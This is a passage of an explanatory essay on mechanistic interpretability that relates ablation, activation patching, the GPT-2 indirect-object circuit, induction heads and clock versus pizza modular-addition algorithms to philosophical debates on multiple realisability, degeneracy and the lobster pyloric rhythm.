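# Multiple realisability and context dependence in interpreting components of neural networks

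## What does it mean to say what a part of a neural network does?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by describing their internal parts. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are set by an automated training process. Engineers choose the arrangement of the operations and the training data, but not what each part ends up doing. Researchers describe that afterwards by studying the trained network. Their descriptions tend to be short, such as "this neuron detects curves" or "this attention head copies names".

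Two problems familiar from biology and the philosophy of science make it hard to catalogue what each part of a network does. A part may do different things in different circumstances (context dependence), and different parts or mechanisms may do the same thing (multiple realisability). A component is any part of a network that an experimenter can single out and intervene on, such as a neuron, an attention head or a piece of the weights. Its functional role is what it responds to and how its output affects later computation. Its context is whatever else the experimenter holds fixed or varies: the input, the task and the state of the rest of the network.

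### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the input, and a stack of layers then modifies that vector step by step. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and later work adopted their description. They treat the vector at each token position as a running total, called the residual stream. The stream itself does no processing; each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in.

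A layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and feed-forward neurons. For position i, a head computes a weight a_ij for every position j up to and including i. The weights sum to one, and a head "attends to" a token when the token's weight is large. The head then adds to position i the sum Σ_j a_ij x_j W, where x_j is the stream at position j and W is a fixed matrix (the OV matrix, for "output" and "value"). The weights determine which positions the information comes from, and W determines what information from those positions is added, so an experimenter can test the two separately.

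Feed-forward neurons work within a single position. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe each neuron as a pattern detector that compares the residual stream with one fixed vector and adds more or less of a second fixed vector to the stream, depending on the match.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function known as softmax converts them into probabilities. Because every component works by addition, the logits break up into a sum, if one leaves aside a rescaling step:

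logits = (input vector + all attention-head outputs + all feed-forward outputs) × unembedding matrix

We can therefore ask how much one head adds to the score of one word. The answer covers only the head's direct effect, though. Later components also receive the head's output and may do something quite different with it.

### Ablation and patching

Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, favours "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification (IOI). They chose it partly because a simple rule solves it: of the two names, give the one that isn't the subject of the last clause. They measured success by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences,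 the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The model is tiny by current standards, but the task is still a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it again because GPT-2 small gets some prompts right and others wrong, and because there is a published circuit to compare against.

The crudest way to find the heads responsible is ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see what changes. One version sets the output to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, though, and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant background, which is perhaps why Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method. They switched to mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. This keeps whatever the head outputs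 for any sentence of that form but removes the information about which name occurred twice. If the behaviour then collapses, the component was necessary for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes ablation as the test of necessity in this sense. This establishes necessity only for the prompts tested and with the rest of the network unchanged.

Activation patching, also known as interchange intervention, is more selective. In the procedure described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on a second prompt with one internal value overwritten by the saved one, and sees how the output changes. Only the differences between the two prompts can produce an effect, so the choice of prompts determines what patching can detect. If the second prompt has Mary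 giving the drink instead of John, but the names and their places in the opening clause stay the same, patching picks out components that track who the indirect object is. If the second prompt is about Alice and Bob instead, patching picks out components that carry the names themselves.

The direction of patching also matters. Patching values from an altered prompt into the original run shows which components are necessary for the behaviour, while patching from the original run into the altered one shows which are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the two tests can give different results. Suppose component C gives the right answer when either A or B supplies a signal. Corrupting just one of them has no effect, because the other still supplies the signal, so both look dispensable. Yet restoring either one in the altered run brings the right answer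 back. If C needs both signals, corrupting either one disrupts the behaviour, and restoring only one has no effect.

Restoring one component's output can also bring a behaviour back when the behaviour depends on other components too. In another of their toy examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output alone recovers the right word, but only because that saved output was computed using what the head copied.

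*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out two further hazards of patching. A transplanted value may conflict with the activations around it and push the network into states it never enters on its own, and one patch can carry several correlated variables at once. By the paper's standard, evidence is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used in the search. Few published claims about single heads meet all four conditions.

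### The name-mover heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching, a variant in which the transplanted value reaches only chosen later components instead of everything downstream. They patched each head's direct path to the logits with values from sentences about random names. For three heads in the last layers, this caused a large drop in the logit difference. At the end of the prompt, heads of this type attend strongly to the indirect object, with an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary". The team guessed that these heads copy whichever name they attend to.

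A separate test, run outside the task, checked the guess that these heads copy names. It took the residual stream at a name's position early in the network, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix as if the head attended only to that name, and measured how often the same name appeared among the top five predictions. It did so more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The three are therefore called "name-mover heads".

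Four earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), steer the name movers towards "Mary" by lowering their attention to "John". They depend on other heads that detect that "John" has already occurred. The full circuit, meaning the subset of components and connections that the researchers credit with the behaviour, has 26 attention heads in seven classes. One class consistently makes the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedges the model's predictions, but did not investigate further.

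The circuit's 26 heads produced 87% of the full model's logit difference when everything outside the circuit was mean-ablated. They did worse on a harder test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compares their behavior. Removing heads at random produced small gaps between the two, but a search for damaging combinations found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference. The circuit therefore describes the intact model on these sentences fairly well but can badly mispredict a damaged one, even though it includes the "backup" heads, which start moving names only when the usual ones are gone. The damaging combinations mixed heads from several classes, mostly without any pattern that Wang and colleagues could interpret, and their paper doesn't explain the gaps.

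The effect measured by patching a single head may also depend on the state of other heads. For example, patching a name mover might shift the logit difference by half a point, but by a different amount after an upstream head has changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one place at a time generally cannot detect this kind of dependence. Suppose component A feeds component B. Patching A makes B recompute, and patching B leaves A at its normal value, so neither experiment can reveal an interaction that appears only when A has changed and B has not responded. Kadu and colleagues therefore tested the missing combinations on the IOI circuit. When they held the name mover's output fixed and changed an S-inhibition head, the name mover's effect barely changed, with a median shift across runs of 2.62% of its usual size.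 A replication on 24 new prompts agreed. This is reassuring for one connection in one small model, but the comparison with control heads remained unresolved, and Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

### Induction heads

The other standard example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues named in 2021. If a text contains the token A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. This requires two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the position after it. The later head, which is the induction head itself, can then attend to the position whose preceding token matches the current one and copy the token there.

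*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a formal definition. On a repeated random sequence of tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching), and its output raises that token's logit (copying). Olsson and colleagues chose this purely behavioural definition because analysing the weights directly was much harder in larger models. They then had to argue separately that heads which pass the test also use the two-head mechanism.

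Their larger hypothesis was that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as the preceding text gets longer. They had causal evidence in small models and mainly correlational evidence in large ones. Later work has added some causal evidence in larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating every induction head in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced accuracy on an artificial sequence task to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. In a model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy fell sharply but stayed above chance. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found a fairly simple structure in the weights that implement an induction head. They proved that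 training a simplified transformer changes its weights only within a 19-dimensional subspace, and observed that three of these dimensions account for the head's appearance.

### Three things "this head does X" can mean

"This head copies names" might mean that the head is active when the network copies names, that it contributes causally to the copying, or that copying names is its function. People often confuse these readings, but each needs its own evidence.

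Correlation is enough to support a claim about a component's activity. A common tool is the probe, a small separate classifier that learns to read some property off a network's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network represents it. Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with a pond. If someone threw in block letters that spell a word, a good enough decoder could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If the values at some layer predict refusal, that shows refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, since something earlier could cause both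 the values and the refusal.

A causal claim needs an intervention. Suppose that overwriting the layer's values changes how often the model refuses. According to Joshi and colleagues, this supports the claim that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will persist against new ways of bypassing refusals.

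Attributing a function to a component requires still more evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role with an example from songbirds. If experimenters suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once. If they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region itself does. The paper argues that to establish a component's role, a researcher should name the operation it supposedly performs and predict what an intervention should change, where, and what should stay the same. The copying test on the name movers comes close to this. It specifies an operation and checks it outside the original task, though only for names,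 and only on the assumption that the head attends perfectly.

The word "function" often has a normative sense in biology. *Issues for Using Semantic Modeling to Represent Mechanisms* (2018) notes that a thing with a function in this sense has something it is supposed to do, and can do it well or badly. Hearts are supposed to pump, but it is much less obvious that an attention head is supposed to do anything, since no designer gave it a task. Interpretability can use a less demanding notion, which Rabiza takes from the philosophy of science in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. In this sense, a part's function is the role it plays, through its activities, within a mechanism.

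### Mechanisms

Philosophers use "mechanism" to mean a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces or maintains some phenomenon (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, 2025). A mechanistic explanation describes the parts, what they do and how their arrangement produces the phenomenon. *Mechanistic?* (2024) traces the name "mechanistic interpretability" to this idea of causal mechanisms, although some researchers reserve the term for explanations that follow a complete causal path from input to output.

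In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that a theory made for cells and brains can be applied to trained networks. They think a trained network resembles an organism more than an ordinary artefact in the respect that matters, because its working organisation emerged in training and nobody designed it. They recommend the strategies of the life sciences: break the behaviour into sub-tasks, assign these to parts, then rebuild the system to check the analysis.

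Kästner and Crook's example is a circuit for detecting curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Chris Olah and colleagues studied around 2020. The circuit spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. Simple edge detectors feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors. To test whether the "curve" neurons were responding only to a few particular curved objects, the researchers tried synthetic images and found that the response didn't depend on fill or colour. One of them then set the weights of a new network by hand to detect curves in the same way, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, one that a false account would probably have failed. Few claims about language models seem to have passed a comparable test. Rabiza builds on the same case.

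*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) frames the task as finding how best to carve a network "at its joints", but Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single set of joints to find. Biologists describe ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which level is the real one. A way of dividing up a network should likewise be judged by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. If that is right, a part has a role only within the mechanism for some phenomenon. For example, "name mover" describes what three heads do when GPT-2 small completes sentences about John and Mary, but not what they do when the model processes a recipe.

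Some parts of the IOI circuit have more than one role. Two of its heads count as induction heads by the standard test because, on repeated random tokens, they find the earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. In the John-and-Mary sentence, their output instead signals to the S-inhibition heads where "John" first appeared. Single neurons raise the same difficulty because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties of the input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports the same of attention heads.

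The same two heads also illustrate the converse difficulty, that one role can have several realisers (a realiser is whatever produces a given function in a particular system). The circuit's duplicate-token heads also signal that "John" has occurred before, by attending directly to the first "John". The induction heads instead attend to the word after it, where an earlier head has left information about "John". Someone who looked for the part of GPT-2 small that detects the repeated name, and stopped after finding one of these kinds of head, would have a correct answer but miss the other kind.

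## When is one function realised in different ways?

We can describe the duplicate-token heads and the two induction heads in GPT-2 small as doing one job in two ways, or as doing two slightly different jobs. The choice depends on how finely we describe the job and on what we count as a different way of doing it. Philosophers have argued over both points since the 1960s, mostly about minds and brains. They speak of multiple realisation when lower-level mechanisms that differ in relevant ways produce the same higher-level function or kind.

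### Putnam's argument

Some philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s held that every type of mental state is a type of brain state, as water is H2O. Hilary Putnam attacked this identity theory in a 1967 paper later republished as *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). He accepted that an identity of this kind could be discovered, since temperature turned out to be mean molecular kinetic energy even though people can know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules. But he thought the claim that pain is a brain state was empirically unlikely.

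The identity theorist has to find a physical-chemical state that a creature's brain is in exactly when the creature is in pain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be capable of that state, and no creature that can't feel pain may be capable of it. Any extraterrestrial that feels pain must have it too. Putnam conceded that evolution might have led different species to share such a state, since octopus and mammal eyes arose from different kinds of cells and (he believed) ended up with virtually identical structures. But the theory covers every psychological state, so one counterexample would refute it. He thought it overwhelmingly probable that hunger, for example, has different physical correlates in an octopus and a mammal. Defining hunger as "this state in mammals or that state in octopuses" would avoid the counterexample, but Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc.

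He proposed instead that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, a view now known as functionalism. His model was a probabilistic automaton, a system with a table that lists, for every combination of internal state and sensory input, the probability of each next state and each motor output. The table defines the states only by their relations to one another and to the inputs and outputs, so a system made of flesh, silicon or anything else could have them. The functional role of a component in a neural network is a similar idea, applied to one part of a system.

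The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* distinguishes multiple realisability, the claim that different physical kinds *could* realise one mental kind, from multiple realisation, the claim that they actually do. The first is enough to refute a strict identity between mental and physical kinds, while only observation can establish the second. Jerry Fodor and Jaegwon Kim both took the phenomenon more or less for granted, but drew opposite conclusions from it about whether higher-level sciences reduce to lower-level ones. Other critics have asked how common it is.

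### The grain objection

Bechtel and Mundale noticed in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997) that Putnam compared hunger and brain states at different levels of detail. Humans and octopuses share "hunger" only if we ignore what they eat, how they look for it and when. Putnam ignored these differences but distinguished brain states down to their chemistry. If we describe hunger and brain states at the same level of detail, the mismatch largely disappears. In a coarse description, both animals are hungry and corresponding parts of their brains are active, while in a fine one, they differ in both their hunger and their brains. Bechtel and Mundale expanded this argument two years later.

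Bechtel and Mundale drew their evidence from how neuroscientists work. Korbinian Brodmann's early twentieth-century map of the cortex, which is still in use, was based on 55 species and gave the same number to areas that he thought corresponded across species. Later researchers divided the macaque's visual cortex into 32 areas, largely by their connections and how the visual field projects onto them, and expected humans to share much of this organisation. Brain-imaging studies average over many people, and Bechtel and Mundale argued that little would remain after averaging if each person's brain did the task in its own way.

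This evidence is weaker than it looks. Brodmann compared mammals, which inherited their cortex from a common ancestor, so we should expect some similarity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lawrence Shapiro, himself a sceptic about multiple realisation, objected that the real test is to find different brains with similar abilities and see what they have in common. Averaging can also conceal differences. Bernard (2023), in *Brain’s Best Kept Secret*, imagines an imprecise machine for taking the square root of 4, which returns values such as 2.01, 1.99 and −2.08. Both +2 and −2 are correct, but averaging many runs gives a wrong answer close to zero.

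Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, argues that neuroscientists have proposed their own concept of multiple realisation, called degeneracy, as an alternative to mapping each function to one structure. They did so partly because imaging studies often find different brain areas active in different people doing the same task, or in the same person on different attempts.

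Still, Bechtel and Mundale's warning applies to neural networks. Suppose two language models each contain a head that copies names. If we count the heads as the same because both copy names, and as different because their weights differ, we will find multiple realisation without investigating how either head works. But the advice to "use the same grain" can't settle hard cases on its own, because there is no common scale for comparing the grain of a category like hunger with that of a pattern of neural activity, so we also need to know which differences matter.

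### Which differences count

Shapiro argued in 2000 that a difference between two things makes them different realisations of a function only if it affects how they perform it. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are not two realisations of "corkscrew", because the metals are equally good for pulling corks. Shapiro then posed a dilemma: either two devices share the properties that matter to the job, in which case they are not different realisations, or they share few of them, in which case hardly any interesting generalisation covers both. For example, one can say little about mousetraps in general except that they can all catch mice.

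Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), turned the requirement into four conditions. They concern two ways of classifying things: a higher-level one (S1), such as a classification of tools by what they are for, and a lower-level one (S2), such as a classification by how they work. Things of types A and B are multiple realisers of a kind if they meet all of these:

1. S1 puts A and B in the same kind.
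2. S2 puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate them in S2 are among those that make them the same in S1.
4. The difference between them in S2 is distinct from the ordinary variation among members of the S1 kind.

Two waiter's corkscrews with handles of different colours fail condition 3, since colour doesn't help remove a cork. If one handle is slightly longer, they pass condition 3, because the handle provides leverage, but fail condition 4, because handle length varies among corkscrews of the same type anyway. A waiter's corkscrew and one with two levers pass all four conditions because their different lever arrangements make each of them a corkscrew, as Levin (2016) explains in a review of the book.

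Kenneth Aizawa, a defender of multiple realisation, asked Polger and Shapiro whether the conditions are necessary, sufficient or both. They answered that the conditions are necessary and sufficient for *evidence* of multiple realisation as they currently understand it, and left open the possibility of further conditions.

The conditions exclude some famous cases that look like one function with very different realisers. In one, experimenters rerouted the visual inputs of young ferrets to the auditory cortex. The animals could still see to some extent, though they did worse than normal ferrets on visual discrimination tests, and their auditory cortex had partly reorganised to resemble visual cortex. Polger and Shapiro conclude that where the function was the same, the realiser was not so different. Levin finds the conditions plausible but worries that they make sameness too easy to establish.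 If a similar arrangement of cells is enough to make two brain states the same physical kind, that kind may be functional rather than physical.

### A worked example

Two invented networks show how the checklist applies to interpretability. Each takes two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1 (the "exclusive or" function). Each network has two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, that use the ReLU rule, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

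*Counting network:* h₁ = ReLU(x + y), h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂

*Comparing network:* h₁ = ReLU(x − y), h₂ = ReLU(y − x), output = h₁ + h₂

The counting network adds up the ones and cancels the total if it reaches two. The comparing network has one neuron for "x without y" and another for "y without x".

| x, y | Counting: h₁, h₂ → output | Comparing: h₁, h₂ → output |
|---|---|---|
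| 0, 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

We can make two altered copies of the counting network. In the permuted copy, the two hidden neurons swap places and take their connections with them. In the rescaled copy, the weights into h₁ are twice as large and the weight out of it is half as large. Both copies give the same output as the original on every input, but their weights, listed in order, differ from the original's.

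| Condition | Original and permuted copy | Original and rescaled copy | Counting and comparing networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same higher-level kind | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. Different lower-level kinds | yes, by list of weights | yes, by list of weights | yes, by what the neurons compute |
| 3. Difference matters to the function | no | yes | yes |
| 4. More than ordinary variation | not reached | no | yes |

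The order of the neurons, like the colour of the handle, makes no difference to how the function is performed. A layer of n neurons can have n! orderings, and if these counted as different realisations, every network would have an enormous number of them. The size of a weight does matter to the computation, so the rescaled copy meets condition 3. But it still counts and corrects in the same way, so the change is like making the handle slightly longer. Only the pair with different algorithms meets all four conditions.

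Ablation can reveal this difference. With h₂ set to zero, the counting network gives a wrong answer only when both inputs are 1, in which case it outputs 2, while the comparing network gives a wrong answer only when x = 0 and y = 1. Reordering or rescaling the neurons does not change these predictions, as long as the experimenter keeps track of which neuron is which.

A sceptic can challenge this verdict in two ways. At a coarser grain, both networks take a weighted sum of two ReLU neurons, so condition 2 fails. At a finer grain, condition 1 fails because the networks have different functions. Given x = y = 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0. One can answer the second challenge by pointing out that this task contains only zeros and ones. But nobody can list all the inputs that matter to a language model, so a claim that two language models perform the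 same function always rests on the inputs tested.

The first challenge is who decides what counts as a lower-level kind. Polger and Shapiro leave this to the relevant science, but the philosopher Mark Couch, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that scientists in one field often disagree about how to classify things. Interpretability has no settled classification of mechanisms. A workable substitute is to treat two mechanisms as different when some intervention that matters to the investigation would give different results on them. The counting and comparing networks differ by that standard, but the permuted and rescaled copies don't.

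### The pyloric rhythm

The best-measured biological case is the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that generates the pyloric rhythm, which moves part of the animal's stomach. In each cycle, a pacemaker group of neurons fires first and inhibits two groups of followers, LP and PY. As the inhibition wears off, the followers rebound and fire, LP before PY. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely the cells and their connections must be tuned to produce this rhythm.

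Prinz and colleagues reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, giving 150 combinations of cells. Each synapse had one of five or six strengths, from zero up to a level that practically fixes the receiving cell's voltage, giving 135,000 combinations of strengths. They simulated every combination of cells with every combination of strengths, 20,250,000 circuits in all, which took several months.

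The neurons fired in the right order in 4,047,375 of the circuits, or 20%. A stricter test required each of 15 measurements of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, to fall within two standard deviations of its average in recordings from 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. They still included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, including zero. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak or absent, and it is also weak in real animals.

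Prinz and colleagues also tried a much finer description of what the circuits do, which helps answer the grain objection that "pyloric rhythm" is too coarse. They picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and kept only the circuits that matched one of these to within 10% on all 15 measurements. The fast circuit had 534 matches, the medium 633 and the slow 207, and most synapses still covered the whole range of strengths. The pacemaker cells varied less freely because they largely set the speed of the rhythm.

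These results come from models, so by themselves they show that many settings would work, not that lobsters use them. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulated circuits is an adequate way to study the matter. Prinz and colleagues acknowledged that real circuits also have to keep working as chemicals in the nervous system alter their cells and synapses, which could rule out many of the settings. However, experimenters had already found that the electrical properties of the same identified neuron differ severalfold between animals, and Bernard reports that later recordings confirmed that animals with the same rhythm differ in structure. The 2026 paper *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* found a similar spread in circuits of simpler artificial neurons. Although the circuits had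 closely matched timing, seven of their 15 parameters covered more than 94% of the allowed range. The sample was too small to show how the parameters depended on one another.

These circuits may fail one of Polger and Shapiro's conditions, condition 4. All the successful circuits have the same basic arrangement of cells that fire on the rebound from inhibition, so one could regard them as a single mechanism with different settings, like corkscrews with longer and shorter handles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that the condition would probably exclude many cases in which a living system keeps its function while its parts change, and may therefore miss something important about how organisms work. Aizawa counts what he calls "compensatory differences" as multiple realisation. These are cases where a change in one property offsets a change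 in another and leaves the result exactly the same.

Whether two mechanisms count as different seems to depend on what one wants to predict. Bernard considers two circuits with matching rhythms and a drug that blocks a particular potassium current. The current is important to the LP neuron in one circuit, so the drug could disrupt the rhythm there. It matters little in the other, where the drug may do nothing. Heat similarly leaves the rhythm stable in some real animals but not in others. The mechanisms are different for someone who wants to know what a drug or a warm day will do to a particular animal, but they may well be the same for someone who wants to know why LP fires before PY.

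### Degeneracy and redundancy

Biologists call the lobster case degeneracy, meaning that structurally different parts or arrangements produce the same result. In redundancy, the parts are copies of one another. But usage varies, and *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska, 2025) applies both words to the genetic code, in which 64 three-letter codons specify only 20 amino acids. The codons UCU, UCC, UCA and UCG all give serine, so a mutation in the last letter does not change the amino acid.

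The toy networks show why it is useful to distinguish redundancy from degeneracy. Suppose one larger network averages the outputs of two copies of the counting network, which is redundancy, and another averages the outputs of one counting and one comparing network, which is degeneracy. Both larger networks behave identically on the task's inputs, and deleting either half of either network halves its output, so this kind of ablation can't distinguish them. But the two counting copies agree on every possible input, while the counting and comparing halves disagree when x and y are both 0.5.

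So redundancy protects against losing a part, but not against an input the design can't handle, because every copy will fail on it. Degenerate parts may fail on different inputs. Each may also have functions the other lacks, so treating one as a spare for the other is risky.

Degeneracy can occur within one individual or between individuals. Ozkirli and colleagues give the example of working memory, in which different people use different strategies for the same task and different brain regions take part. One person may also use different strategies on tasks that supposedly measure the same thing. Similarly, two neural networks may each have a single, different mechanism, or one network may contain several, and finding one of these situations is not evidence for the other.

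### Three relations that are easy to confuse

Multiple realisation, in which many mechanisms perform one function, differs from the case where one component has many roles. Kelso (2012), in *Multistability and metastability*, calls the latter multifunctionality and describes it as the complement of degeneracy, in which different structures serve the same function. The jaw, tongue and teeth are multifunctional because people use them both to speak and to chew. Writing shows degeneracy, since people can do it with a pen held in the hand or attached to the big toe. Either one rules out a one-to-one map between structures and functions, which may be why writers often treat them together. Bechtel and Mundale, for instance, define Putnam's claim as covering both.

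The counting network can illustrate multifunctionality if we add a second output that copies h₂, which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The neuron h₂ then lowers the "exactly one" output and raises the "both" output. It responds to the same inputs as before, but its effect depends on which output we look at. This doesn't mean that the network has two mechanisms for either task.

Many explanations can also fit one network. Putnam noted that a single physical system can realise many different automata at the same time, depending on how one describes its states. If two research teams publish different accounts of how a model adds numbers, the model may contain two mechanisms, or the teams may have described one mechanism in two ways. Only the first case is multiple realisation. How many rival explanations can fit the same network is a separate empirical and mathematical question.

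On one account of the counting network, h₁ holds the number of ones and h₂ cancels the total when it reaches two. On another, h₁ means "at least one", h₂ means "both", and the output is "at least one but not both". If we read any output above 0.5 as "yes" and everything else as "no", both accounts correctly predict the answer whenever we replace the value of either neuron with its value on any other input. They give different predictions only if we read the output as a number. For example, if we take h₁ = 2 from the case where both inputs are 1 and put it into the case where only x is 1, the counting account predicts that the output will rise from 1 to 2, which it does. The "at least one" account predicts no change, because it treats 1 and 2 as the same.

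## Do separately trained networks solve a task by the same mechanism?

Training a neural network twice from different random starting weights produces different final weights but usually similar performance. The hand-made counting and comparing networks don't show that training ever produces two mechanisms for one task. Many interpretability researchers have hoped that training mostly produces one mechanism per task, an idea that Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 as the universality hypothesis. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the claim that networks learning related tasks converge to similar internal solutions, whatever their architecture or starting weights.

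Much future work depends on whether separately trained networks solve a task by the same mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, quotes Olah and colleagues on the two extremes. If this hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features that applied to every model. If it were mostly false, they would have to study a few socially important models and hope they stopped changing every year.

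### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 7 + 8 is 3 modulo 12. It is a popular test case because researchers can check a network on every possible input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59.

The networks they analysed most closely place the numbers around a circle. The number a has the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus, and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. When k = 1, the numbers are in order, as on a clock face. Other values of k order them differently. A trained network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

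Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described a "clock" algorithm, which adds the two angles. The coordinates of the combined angle involve products such as cos(wa) × cos(wb), and attention can supply these because a head multiplies its attention weights by the information it moves. Zhong and colleagues took that option away by fixing the attention weights at a constant. The resulting network seemed to use a different method, the "pizza", which starts from the midpoint of the two points. For each candidate answer c, one circle contributes this much to the logit:

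clock: Q = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: Q = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both formulas normally give the right answer the highest score, but the pizza formula has an extra factor that depends on how far apart a and b are.

With k = 1, each step modulo 12 is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. To compute 7 + 8, the clock adds these angles to get 450°, which is the same as 90°, the position of 3. The logit for 3 is cos 0° = 1, and the logits for its neighbours, 2 and 4, are cos 30°, or about 0.87.

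The pizza averages the points (−0.87, −0.50) and (−0.50, −0.87) to get (−0.68, −0.68). This midpoint lies inside the circle at 225°, which is half of 450°. The sum 1 + 2 is also 3, but its midpoint lies at 45°, on the other side of the centre. All pairs that add up to 3 have midpoints on this one line, and the points nearest the line form two opposite slices of the disc, which explains the name. To find the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle, so that both slices lead to the same place. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. For a midpoint (x, y), the network computes roughly

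α = |x| − |y| = 0

β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 = 0.97

The point (α, β) lies at 90°, the position of 3. Comparing it with each candidate's position gives 3 a logit of 0.97, while 2 and 4 get 0.84.

The extra factor barely matters for 7 and 8, which are neighbours, but it can also wipe out the signal completely:

| Sum modulo 12 | Right answer | Clock logit for it | Pizza logit for it |
|---|---|---|---|
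| 7 + 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is its centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although the answer is different. At the centre, the pizza algorithm gives every candidate answer a logit of zero.

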